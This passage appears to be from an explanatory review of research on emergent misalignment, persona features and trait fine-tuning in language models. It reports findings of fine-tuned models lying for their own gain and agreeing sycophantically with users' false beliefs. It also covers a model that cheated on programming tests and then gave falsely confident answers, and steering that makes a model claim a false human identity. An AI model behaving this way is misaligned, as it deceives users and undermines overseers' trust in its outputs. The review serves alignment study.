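*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning partly erodes a model's ability to tell characters apart. When models fine-tuned on harmful data were asked to fill in questionnaires in various roles, they chose more extreme ratings and answered repeated questions less consistently. Such damage could exist alongside a shift towards a bad character and might account for some of the inconsistency.

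### An explanation without personas

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, and that talk of an evil persona is misleading. They expect a model trained to answer some prompts badly to also answer similar prompts badly, where "similar" means similar inside the network.

To measure it, they took the model before fine-tuning and recorded its internal activity on every training prompt. This gave a long list of numbers for each prompt, which they averaged into a single list, the centroid. The distance of a new prompt from the training data is then

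distance = 1 − cos(activity on the new prompt, centroid)

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Li and colleagues calculated this measure for 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They then fine-tuned the model and had another model rate how evil its answers were.

In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training data got more evil answers. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that distance predicted the order perfectly. Before fine-tuning it was only −0.07, so the pattern came from the training. The −0.73 somewhat overstates the support for the theory, because the researchers averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the result from the network layer that worked best. Zhang and colleagues' more modest success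 with individual questions probably better indicates how well anyone can predict a single answer.

One of three further results supporting Li and colleagues' account comes from an experiment in which they changed the format of the training examples but kept the content. For instance, they turned bad medical advice into a function that returns the bad advice. The code versions caused 52.5% less misalignment on average than the advice versions. This makes sense if similarity between the training examples and the test questions matters, because the questions look more like requests for advice than like code.

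They also tested the claim that different harmful datasets push models in one shared "misaligned" direction. Models trained on medical and financial advice did shift in similar directions, but the insecure-code model's direction was almost unrelated to the medical one. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model instead raised the rate to 15.3%.

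Finally, they compared the emergently misaligned models with models that had been told to play a villain. They reasoned that if emergent misalignment were a switch to an evil character, both kinds of model should be evil on the same sorts of prompt.

| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown eight evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
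| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |

*Correlation between distance from the insecure-code data and how evil the answers are.*

Li and colleagues' conclusion that only fine-tuning produces the pattern holds on average, but in Olmo the instruction to be evil produced it just as strongly. The instructed models also differ so much from one another that it is hard to say what an evil persona should look like on this measure.

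### How to tell the two explanations apart

Li and colleagues' results are strong evidence against the idea that fine-tuning changes a model's character completely and uniformly. They are weaker evidence against the persona selection model, according to which training can make a bad character more likely in some contexts than in others. We would expect the largest change in the contexts most like the training data. Betley and colleagues had already noticed that their model was more misaligned when they asked it to answer in the form of Python code.

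The change of format is ambiguous as well, because a persona account would also predict that the code version does less damage. A function that returns a false sentence could be a test case or a joke, so it is weaker evidence of a bad author than an assistant that lies directly to a patient in the same words.

The data-similarity account does not easily explain the security-class control. A request for insecure code for a class is still a coding prompt, presumably about as far from "I feel bored" as any other coding prompt. Distance can help predict which questions the training will affect, but it does not explain why the effect disappears when the request has an innocent reason. Explaining that requires some measure of what the answers imply, and intent is an obvious candidate.

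Distance also predicted almost none of the variation in answers when Li and colleagues changed a question's wording but kept its meaning. Adding a few random tokens to the end could make the answers far more or less evil. A direction they fitted to the fine-tuned models' scores predicted this variation better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75. These swings are also hard to explain with personas, since a person's character doesn't normally depend on a stray word at the end of a question.

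Some evidence supports the view that the model learns a character. In one of Betley and colleagues' later experiments, a pretrained model fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 58% of the time when the speakers were labelled as a user and an assistant, but under 6% of the time when both were labelled as users. After fine-tuning on secure code, both rates were below 3%. The learned behaviour seems tied largely to the assistant's role. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) could also raise or lower misalignment by adjusting internal features linked to bad characters.

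Other evidence fits the similarity account better. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found that how far a behaviour spreads depends on the particular pair of subjects, and that this pattern is much the same across different models. Betley and colleagues could not reproduce emergent misalignment by putting examples of insecure code in the prompt, although such examples should also be evidence about the Assistant's character when they appear there. Li and colleagues cite later work that produced the effect with narrow examples in a prompt, which weakens this objection.

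The bird-name model would make a better test than any of the harmful ones. Researchers could collect two equal-sized sets of questions, matched for distance from the bird prompts in the original model's internal representations. One set would cover matters where someone from 1838 would answer differently from us, such as the fastest way to send a message, and the other would cover matters where they wouldn't, such as the sum of two numbers. If the model has taken on a character, it should give dated answers about messages even when the questions are very distant from the bird prompts. If the behaviour depends on similarity to those prompts, dated answers should become less common with distance, however much someone from 1838 would have disagreed with us.

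A second test would change the similarity on purpose. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) comes close, using system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The researchers first used unrelated web text to train a model to respond under one system prompt as it did with none. The effects of later fine-tuning under that prompt spread more widely to other contexts. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the suspected cause. But they measured the distance between personas as a distance between internal representations, so the result fits either explanation. A decisive test would make two contexts more similar without making the speaker in them more similar.

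### Every model was already a broad imitator

Every model in these experiments, including GPT-4o and the Qwen models, had been trained on an enormous range of human writing before it was fine-tuned on insecure code. The results therefore show that narrow fine-tuning data don't guarantee a narrow change in a model that began as a broad imitator. They can't show what narrow data would do to a model without that background, such as the furniture company's original price predictor.

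They also don't prove that the background causes the spread, though the *Terminator* result is hard to explain without it. Wen and colleagues found a further hint when they fine-tuned versions of OLMo3, saved at different points in its pretraining, on the same insecure code. Some became more misaligned while others became slightly safer, so what a model has learned in pretraining can change even the direction of the effect. But all of these versions had read trillions of tokens of the same general text, so none shows how a model that had never imitated people would respond to the fine-tuning.

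The missing control is a model trained only on code, with the comments and documentation removed. It could not answer questions in English, such as what it would do with one wish, but researchers could fine-tune it to leave security holes in one kind of program and check whether it began to sabotage other kinds, for example by deleting files or leaking passwords. If it did, the spread of harmful behaviour could not depend on having learned human characters from ordinary prose.

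## Training a model on a human trait

In the insecure-code experiment, researchers trained models on one kind of task and the models' character changed. Other researchers have trained character directly, fine-tuning models towards a trait such as warmth or narcissism. If traits tend to go together in models as some do in people, a furniture company that trains its sales model to be friendly may also teach it to tell customers what they want to hear, a failing that often accompanies friendliness.

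### Narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy

Psychologists group three antisocial traits together as the Dark Triad. Narcissists have a grandiose view of themselves, Machiavellian people manipulate others strategically, and psychopathic people feel little for others. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) studied these traits in 318 adults and then tried to create them in language models.

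The adults filled in a 27-item Dark Triad questionnaire and an empathy scale, then played several games and answered 20 moral dilemmas. Half the dilemmas were about harming someone for a greater good, and the rest were about harm that is wrong under both rule-based and utilitarian ethics. In a message game, participants could earn more by lying to a stranger, who then earned less.

People who scored high on Machiavellianism, narcissism or psychopathy tended to report more pleasure at other people's pain. Machiavellian people also accepted harm for a greater good more often, while narcissistic people lied more in the message game and rated themselves better at reading emotions. Neither people's answers to the dilemmas nor their lying in the game improved the prediction of psychopathy once the analysis included empathy, age and gender.

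Lulla and colleagues then fine-tuned seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The training data paired each item from other questionnaires about the trait with the most extreme answer. For example, the Machiavellian dataset trained models to strongly agree that "It is wise to flatter important people". That dataset had only 36 items, the narcissism dataset had 40 and the psychopathy dataset had 64. The researchers dropped 20 of the psychopathy items for OpenAI's models because they broke the company's usage policies.

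| Measure | Before training | Machiavellian | Narcissistic | Psychopathic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism score (1–5) | 2.73 | 4.22 | 3.81 | 3.96 |
| Narcissism score (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.60 | 3.69 | 3.44 |
| Psychopathy score (1–5) | 2.16 | 3.86 | 3.36 | 3.58 |
| Accepts harm for a greater good | 50% | 71% | 68% | 71% |
| Accepts harm that both theories reject | 22% | 54% | 40% | 50% |
| Lies for its own gain | 34% | 48% | 54% | 51% |
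| Tells a truth that helps the other player | 80% | 74% | 60% | 67% |

*Averages over seven models, each tested five times.*

The models became more antisocial on every measure in the table, and some details match the human results. The narcissistic models lied the most and scored highest on reading emotions. All three kinds of model also reported more pleasure at others' pain.

But the models match people much less closely in what distinguishes one trait from another. Every version scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait it was trained on, and the Machiavellian data raised psychopathy scores more than the psychopathy data did. The psychopathic models accepted harm in the dilemmas almost as often as the Machiavellian ones, although the dilemmas hadn't helped predict psychopathy in people. The Machiavellian models changed most on the harm that both theories reject, whereas the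 greater-good dilemmas were the ones that predicted Machiavellianism in people. The training seems to have mostly produced one general antisocial shift, with small differences between the traits.

Some of the best matches concern narcissism, where the human results are weakest. Lulla and colleagues tested how well their measures predicted each trait in people left out of the analysis. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the score was 0.54 for psychopathy, 0.26 for Machiavellianism and −0.09 for narcissism. The human pattern that the narcissistic models seem to reproduce may therefore be largely noise.

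### Whether the test repeats the training

Lulla and colleagues used a test questionnaire that shared no items with the training data, which rules out simple memorisation. But the two sets of questions are about much the same topics, and a model that has learned to agree with one statement about flattery will probably agree with another. Its scores on the second questionnaire therefore reveal little about how it would treat a customer.

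The dilemmas and the message game are better tests, though they also overlap with the training data. The models learned from the Machiavellian items to strongly disagree that there is no excuse for lying, and to strongly agree that they would cheat if they were unlikely to get caught. They learned from the psychopathy items to deny feeling guilty when they hurt others. Lulla and colleagues are right that the data contain no explicit instructions to deceive or to reject empathy, but a model doesn't have to generalise far from these answers to tell a selfish lie.

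The narcissism data are more informative because they are mostly about vanity and leadership. A few items mention influencing or manipulating people, but none is about hurting anyone. The models trained on them still became almost twice as likely to accept harm that both theories reject.

Even this result has two other possible explanations. One is that the models were following instructions. The system prompt told them they were simulating personality profiles for research and should show the behaviour associated with the trait. A model that recognised a narcissism questionnaire could have used what it knew about narcissists to play one, without having become more inclined to act like one.

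The fine-tuning also made the models worse at following instructions in general. Several of the rates in the table moved towards 50%, the score a model would get by answering at random. This loss of ability could therefore account for some of the extra lies and acceptance of unjustified harm. It can't explain the results on the greater-good dilemmas, where the models started at about 50% and moved away from it.

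### Skills that change with the character

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BIG5-CHAT*, tried to avoid this circularity by training on the way people with different personalities write. They started with 846,304 Facebook posts, each labelled with its author's scores for the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They fine-tuned an "expert" model on the posts for each trait and used it to influence another model as that model wrote everyday dialogue. To choose each word, they combined the two models' scores for it:

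combined score = base score + γ × expert score

"BIG5-CHAT: Shaping LLM Personalities Through Training on Human-Grounded Data" steers a language model's output with a second model, the expert, trained to express a personality trait. A larger weight on the expert, γ, makes its personality show more strongly. The paper uses this method to generate 100,000 short dialogues, half showing a high level of a trait and half a low level. It then fine-tunes Llama 3 on the dialogues and tests the model's reasoning.

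| Trait | High level | Low level | Level linked to better reasoning in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 60.9 | 56.9 | High |
| Agreeableness | 60.4 | 57.2 | High |
| Openness | 60.5 | 58.9 | High |
| Extraversion | 60.0 | 61.1 | Low |
| Neuroticism | 58.7 | 61.2 | Low |

*Average scores of the 70-billion-parameter model across five kinds of reasoning test.*

The differences are small, but all five are in the same direction as in people. Li, Liu and colleagues, however, count openness as a mismatch because its benefit was clear only in mathematics. The effects of a trait also depend partly on how the model learned it. When they used a training method that contrasts a preferred reply with a rejected one, high agreeableness and high openness were associated with slightly worse reasoning, and high neuroticism lowered the mathematics score to 22.1, compared with 62.5 for low neuroticism.

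The test instructions named the trait and its level, as the training instructions had, so a model that gave careless answers may also have done so only because it was told to be careless.

Prompts can change a model's skill a great deal without any training. Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, began their prompts with phrases such as "If you were a 4-year-old" and gave the models three kinds of task.

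In one test, Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, played a game of choosing between two slot machines with unknown payouts. It earned more when it played older characters, but its earnings stopped rising after age 20. As an older character, it also explored less and chose the machine that seemed better more often, as people do when they grow up. On exam questions, it did best when it played an expert in the exact subject, and it did better as an expert in a related field than in an unrelated one.

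In the third task, the models described types of birds and cars, and an image classifier tried to identify photographs from the descriptions. Using ChatGPT's descriptions of cars, the classifier correctly identified about 4% of the photographs when ChatGPT played a two-year-old and 54.9% when it played a 20-year-old. ChatGPT had the same knowledge of cars under both prompts but didn't use all of it when playing the two-year-old, just as Maia-2 doesn't use all of its chess ability when it blunders at a low rating setting.

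Changing the persona changed the models' biases as well as their skill. ChatGPT described cars better as a man than as a woman, and Vicuna described birds better as a woman. ChatGPT described both birds and cars better as a white person than as a black person, while Vicuna described cars better as a black person. The prompts included nothing about what these characters knew, so the differences must have come from associations the models had already learned. A company that tells its model to be "an experienced salesman" may likewise get other traits the model associates with salesmen.

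### Warmth and agreement with false beliefs

Many companies want a warm assistant. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to make their tone warmer without changing their content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and two sizes of Llama.

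They then tested the models on trivia, medical exam questions, common misconceptions and prompts that invited conspiracy theories. The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the task. The warm models made more errors on every task, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was largest for medical questions, at 8.6 points, and smallest for trivia, at 4.9. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above these averages.

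The gap between the warm and original models also depended on what else the user said.

| User's message | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 points |
| Question with admiration for the model | 5.2 points |
| Question with sadness | 11.9 points |
| Question with a false belief | 11.0 points |
| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

In the paper's example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model sympathises and agrees. People similarly tell white lies to spare a friend's feelings. The warm model is the clearest case of a welcome trait bringing a human-like failing with it. A sales model that agrees with an anxious customer that an expensive chair will cure their back pain has misled them, even if that isn't manipulation.

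Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct tone, to check whether any fine-tuning would have had the same effect. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The cold models were always more accurate than the warm models, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

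An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), used the cold control on only two models. The version that *Nature* published in April 2026 added GPT-4o, softened the title to say that warmth "can" reduce accuracy, and acknowledged that the warm and cold replies might differ in more than warmth.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) later disputed the conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They fine-tuned three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source. They also trained on the original replies with no change of tone, a control that Ibrahim and colleagues didn't have.

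| Test and model | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions: Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 65% | 65% |
| Common misconceptions: Qwen3-8B | 82% | 73% | 76% |
| Common misconceptions: DeepSeek-R1 | 73% | 70% | 71% |
| Trivia: Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 64% | 60% |
| Trivia: Qwen3-8B | 54% | 49% | 45% |
| Trivia: DeepSeek-R1 | 49% | 35% | 44% |

*Share of correct answers.*

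Training on the original replies did about as much damage as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the damage to a mismatch between training on long chats and testing mostly on single questions. Their test of agreement with users provides little evidence, because all three models already gave the agreeable answer more than 93% of the time before training.

If mismatched data were the whole explanation, however, the cold models should have become less accurate too. Model size may explain why the two controls gave different results. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold control on larger models, and the only model in their study that lost general knowledge was the smallest. The controls also used different replies, because GPT-4o had rewritten both the warm and the cold ones, while Shi and colleagues used ChatGPT's own words. Training the same large model on all three versions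 of the replies would show which difference matters.

Some of Shi and colleagues' other results suggest that warmth does reduce accuracy and honesty. Prompting GPT-4o-mini to be warm cut its trivia score from 73% to 62%, with no training that could have damaged it. Another experiment used data that matched the tests better and measured whether models contradicted their own beliefs under pressure. Warm training lowered honesty in all three models, and Llama's fell from 50% to 27%. Models that learned to vary their tone with the subject were more honest than the warm ones in every case.

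### Three explanations for traits that go together

A warm model might agree with false beliefs because the two go together in human writing. People who are being kind often soften bad news, and a model that learns to sound kind may learn to do the same. The style of the training data could also cause the errors. If warm replies often open with "You're right", for example, a model that copies the phrase may go on to agree with whatever the user said. Or the fine-tuning may have weakened earlier training that taught the model to be accurate and safe, in which case the trait itself hardly matters.

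| Explanation | Controls that test it |
|---|---|
| Correlations learned from human text | Produce the trait with a prompt alone; compare the side effects with trait correlations in people; change the pretraining text |
| Style of the training data | Keep the content and change the wording; adjust for length; have a different model write the examples |
| Loss of earlier training | Train on similar data without the trait, or with the opposite trait; test whether the model still refuses harmful requests |

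Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, and most did as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. These results and those of the cold models are evidence against a general loss of earlier training. As a similar control, Lulla and colleagues trained "light" models on the same questionnaires with opposite answers, and these models' average Dark Triad score fell from 2.73 to 1.89. If the training had only weakened the models' good behaviour, the light models should have become darker too.

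Neither control separates the effect of human correlations from the effect of style, because reversing the trait also reverses the style. Ibrahim and colleagues did test one aspect of style, length. The warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for this only reduced the extra errors from 7.4 points to 7.0.

The broadest set of controls comes from Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They pushed three models towards each of 24 traits in turn, using prompts, examples, fine-tuning and reward training, and measured the effect on the other 23:

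spillover from A to B = score on B after training for A − score on B before

A test of the human-text explanation used Claude Opus 5.5's list of how strongly the corresponding traits correlate in people to predict the spillover from fine-tuning. The rank correlation between the predictions and the results was 0.32, rising to 0.41 for the pairs of traits most strongly linked in people.

Hunter and colleagues predicted each change better when they ignored the trained trait and used the average effect of training on the other traits, which gave a correlation of 0.58. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the average came from the same models' results, while the psychological prediction used none of them. But it suggests that much of the spillover would have happened whichever trait was trained.

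In Qwen3.5-9B, these general changes pointed strongly towards the model's base version. The model refused fewer harmful requests and showed less care for the user, as would be expected if it had lost some of its earlier training. Fine-tuning on neutral data, which the researchers designed to teach no trait, moved Qwen in the same direction but only about a third as far on those two measures. Something in the trait datasets, possibly their style, must therefore have added to the effect.

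The style of the training data, or at least its source, seems to matter. In an earlier version of their experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples written by three different models. With two of the three sets of examples, Llama's traits clearly moved towards those of the model that wrote them, on top of any effect of the intended trait. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) looked for a connection between personality and features of the training text, such as sentence length and the share of commands, but found no simple rule. For example, text full of commands didn't make a model especially extraverted.

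The human-text explanation has support from studies that involve no new training. Salewski and colleagues found that prompting a model to play a character was enough to bring out that character's biases, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm prompts also reduced accuracy, though less consistently than training did. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) built a representation of each trait separately inside Qwen 2.5-7B, without any information about how traits relate. The relations between these representations still matched a structure other researchers had derived from millions of human ratings. So models learn which traits go together in people, but that doesn't prove that training on one trait brings out the others. To test that directly, someone could pretrain small models on text in which warm people are as frank as cold ones, then train them for warmth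 and see whether they still agree with false beliefs.

Hunter and colleagues found some side effects that are the opposite of what human psychology predicts. Fine-tuning models to be cooperative made them less agreeable and more willing to help with harmful requests. Across all their experiments, sycophancy tended to correlate with narcissism and power-seeking rather than with agreeableness, which doesn't fit the idea that a sycophantic model is like a kind friend who tells white lies. The side effects of reward training had a correlation of only 0.42 with those of fine-tuning on examples. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona selection model is partly right but leaves a lot unexplained, including why the training method matters so much.

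## What interpretability shows about stored characters

According to the persona selection model, narrow fine-tuning can change many behaviours at once because it brings out a character that the model already contains. A model's answers can't show whether this is right, because a bad character created by fine-tuning could give the same answers as one that was already there. Researchers have therefore looked for the characters inside the network.

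As a language model reads each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Another list of the same length defines a direction, and researchers can measure how strongly the activations point along it. Some directions correspond to recognisable concepts. One way to find them is to subtract the average activations on one kind of text from those on another. Another is to train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rebuilds the activations by adding together a few directions, called features, from a very large set. To test whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers steer the model by adding the direction while it runs:

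h′ = h + αv

Here *h* is the activations, *v* is the direction and α is the strength of the push. A negative α pushes the other way, and researchers can also remove the part of *h* that lies along *v*. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) compares steering to a "blunt instrument", because a push strong enough to change behaviour sometimes makes replies incoherent or cuts them short.

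### The toxic persona feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the base model of GPT-4o, so its 2.1 million features describe what the model had learned before any chat training. They fine-tuned the chat version on wrong answers in one subject at a time, such as health or car maintenance, and looked for features that had become more active on 44 unrelated questions. They steered the model with 1,000 candidate features and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

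OpenAI's researchers call the strongest one the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it is most active on the words of morally questionable people. Examples include a German fighter pilot laughing about firing on a crowd, a fan-fiction character scheming to trap Harry Potter into marriage, and a man boasting about his system for seducing women. Adding this feature to ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models almost eliminated misalignment after training on insecure code, but reduced it less after training on bad legal advice.

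The feature can also give early warning of misalignment. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model gave no misaligned answers at that level. Misaligned answers appeared when bad examples made up 25% of the training data for health advice and 75% for code.

The toxic persona is only part of the explanation. Six of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, satire or understatement. Turning up the toxic persona led to more illegal suggestions but not to more factual errors, while turning up a sarcasm feature did cause factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and they gave more absurd answers. This makes sense if training favours whichever author fits the examples, since someone who tells you never to see a doctor may well be joking.

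The most relevant result for a sales model comes from versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini that had learned to cheat on programming tests. They scored zero on the general misalignment questions but more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools they didn't have. One feature that had become more active in the cheating GPT-4o was for conversations in which one character deceives another. Turning up this feature in ordinary GPT-4o increased the false confidence, but turning up the toxic persona feature did not, so dishonesty and open malice seem to be at least partly separate in the model. A fuller test would be to turn down the deception feature in the cheating model and check whether the model became more honest.

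Wang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) found emergent misalignment easy to reverse. Retraining the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code brought its misalignment close to zero, and a similar number of examples of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Good examples from another subject apparently suppressed the broad misalignment without fully removing the tendency to write insecure code.

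### The Assistant Axis

The Assistant's good character also seems to come partly from people the model read about. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three chat models answer the same 240 questions while playing 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They averaged the activations for each role and found the direction along which the roles differed most. In every model, fanciful roles such as bard and trickster were at one end and roles such as reviewer and analyst were at the other. The ordinary Assistant was very close to the reviewer and analyst end. They defined the Assistant Axis as the ordinary Assistant's average activations minus the average across all the roles.

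Lu and colleagues tested whether chat training had created this axis by extracting it from two chat models and adding it to base models, which had no chat training. When the base models completed openings such as "My job is to", adding the axis made them describe therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals more often, and a religious purpose less often. The Assistant therefore seems to inherit much of its manner from helpful people and to acquire its identity as an AI later.

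Steering a chat model away from the Assistant brings back other human characters and styles of writing. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen3-32B normally identified itself as a language model. After steering, it identified itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose. A customer told about Alex Carter's career would be told a lie, even though nobody had trained the model to deceive.

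Distance from the Assistant is only a rough guide to bad behaviour. Lu and colleagues had Qwen play a role in one exchange, then asked it a harmful question in the next. Harmful answers became more common as the role moved away from the Assistant, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But Qwen gave more harmful answers after playing a demon than after playing an angel, though the two roles were about equally far from the Assistant. The axis measures how far a character is from the Assistant, and both good and bad characters can be far from it.

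Models also drift along the axis during ordinary conversations. They stayed near the Assistant when simulated users wanted help with code or writing, but moved away when users discussed emotional problems or asked the model about its own nature. To limit this, Lu and colleagues set a minimum value, τ, for the activations along the axis:

h′ = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the current value along the axis. If τ is 5 and the value drops to 2, the formula adds 3 units of *v*. If the value is already above 5, nothing changes. This cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that tell a model to play a harmful character, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. It would probably do less about a failing that the Assistant shows while fully in character.

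### Blocking a character during training

Steering shows that a direction can cause bad behaviour, but fine-tuning might cause it in some other way. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this by finding a set of directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and blocking them while fine-tuning the model on bad data.

Nadaf first had the model answer a question under a neutral prompt. The model then read that answer twice, once after a description of a writer who gives "dangerously reckless and harmful guidance" and once after a description of a careful, helpful one. Because the answer was identical both times, the difference in activations over its words reflected what the model had been told about the writer. Nadaf repeated this with 12 pairs of descriptions in each of four subjects (medicine, finance, sport and code) and kept the four main directions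 of difference for each subject.

The directions for different subjects overlapped by 51%, compared with less than 0.1% for random directions, so the model represents a reckless doctor and a reckless programmer in partly the same way. Writing style explains little of this overlap, because about 82% of the shared structure lay outside the equivalent structure for style.

| Treatment of the model | Broadly misaligned answers |
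|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on narrow bad data | 27.7% |
| Same, with the reckless-writer directions removed throughout training | 0.0% |
| Same, with random directions removed throughout training | 27.5% |
| Never fine-tuned, with the reckless-writer directions added | Up to 45.4% |

These results are the strongest evidence that a bad character exists before narrow fine-tuning. Nadaf fixed the directions before training any bad model, so the bad training can't have created them. The directions matter more for learning the behaviour than for showing it later, since removing them from an already misaligned model eliminated only about a third of its misalignment.

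Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, and its score for that behaviour fell from 0.902 to zero. The procedure may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad adviser, not just its tendency to act like one. Without that ability, the model would learn neither the narrow behaviour nor the broad one. However, the score fell to zero partly because Nadaf measured both behaviours on the same alignment scale.

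The experiment also failed to reproduce the contrast that best supports the persona account, in which insecure code causes little broad misalignment if the user wants it for a class. Nadaf's models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on ordinary insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version, the opposite of the expected pattern. The expected difference did appear in the first training step, where ordinary insecure code pushed the model harder towards misaligned answers, but it was only about 7% as large as the push that the two datasets had in common.

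All of this comes from one model with 14 billion parameters. It had already been through chat training, so we can't tell from Nadaf's results whether the reckless-writer directions came from pretraining or from later training that taught the model what to avoid. The directions overlap considerably with the Assistant Axis, so later training remains a possible source, although removing only the part outside that axis still reduced misalignment to zero.

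### The same bad data spread over four subjects

Nadaf also tested directly whether broader bad data cause broader misbehaviour. Each training run used 230,447 tokens. Four runs each used data on a single subject, and another divided the tokens equally among insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports.

If a model learns what kind of person wrote its examples, bad advice spread over several subjects should cause more misalignment than the same amount of bad advice on one subject. Someone who gives bad medical advice might only be ignorant of medicine, but someone who gives bad advice on four subjects is more likely to be reckless in general. If each subject just adds its own side effects, spreading the same amount of data over more subjects should not increase misalignment.

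Nadaf measured how much training raised the log-probability of a fixed set of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. One control combined the weight changes from four models, each trained separately on a quarter of the data. The other was a model trained on an equally varied mixture of harmless data.

| Training | Rise in log-probability of misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Insecure code only | 111.8 |
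| Bad medical advice only | 120.8 |
| Risky financial advice only | 120.3 |
| Extreme sports only | 117.7 |
| All four, same total amount | 128.2 |
| Four quarter-size models combined | 115.6 |
| Four harmless datasets | 115.2 |

The four-subject mixture had the largest effect, about 11 units above the average for a single subject and about 13 above each control. Harmless data produced 115 units of the 128-unit rise, so most of the rise did not come from bad content. Nadaf had decided in advance that the extra effect of training on the subjects together would count as large if it reached about 47 units, but it reached 12.6.

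The result also depends on whether the measure accounts for good answers, which training made more probable too. When Nadaf subtracted that rise, the bad mixture was still 6.3 units ahead of the harmless mixture but fell 9.2 units behind the four combined models.

The model's actual answers don't confirm that training on more subjects increases misalignment. After the four-subject training, 26.9% of answers were misaligned, compared with an average of 15.4% after training on one subject, but the difference was not statistically reliable. With a mixture of only code and finance, the rate was 41.0%. With the harmless mixture it was only 1.0%, so the harmful content of the data clearly mattered.

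Nadaf concludes that spreading bad data over more subjects makes the problem worse. The evidence for this is weak, but there is no sign that spreading it out helps. A furniture company with some dishonest examples shouldn't expect to reduce their effect by adding equally dishonest ones from complaints, invoices and delivery chats. The experiment is less informative about whether to imitate a whole salesperson, because it varied only the subjects of the fine-tuning data and started every run from the same broadly pretrained model.

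### Text about villains and text by ordinary people

Vetter and colleagues looked for the kind of pretraining text that such features come from. They first compared models fine-tuned on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice with models fine-tuned on good advice. In all four models they studied, the harmful advice strengthened features for jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around safety training), sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. It weakened features for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant.

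Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection with alignment. The researchers picked out 126 that seemed relevant, and about a fifth of these caused misalignment when turned up. Randomly chosen features almost never did. The strongest feature, in Gemma 3 27B, is most active on requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant. Turning it up made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5-7B, turning up the strongest feature, which the researchers labelled "Machiavellian Strategist", made 16% of answers misaligned.

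Vetter and colleagues then ranked a million web pages by how active the harmful features were on them. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and coercive control, and sarcastic opinion pieces. Many were blogs or fan pages. Some features were active on pages that shared a mocking tone but no common subject. The pages came from a public collection because the models' own pretraining data are secret, so they show what sort of text activates each feature but don't prove that such text created the feature.

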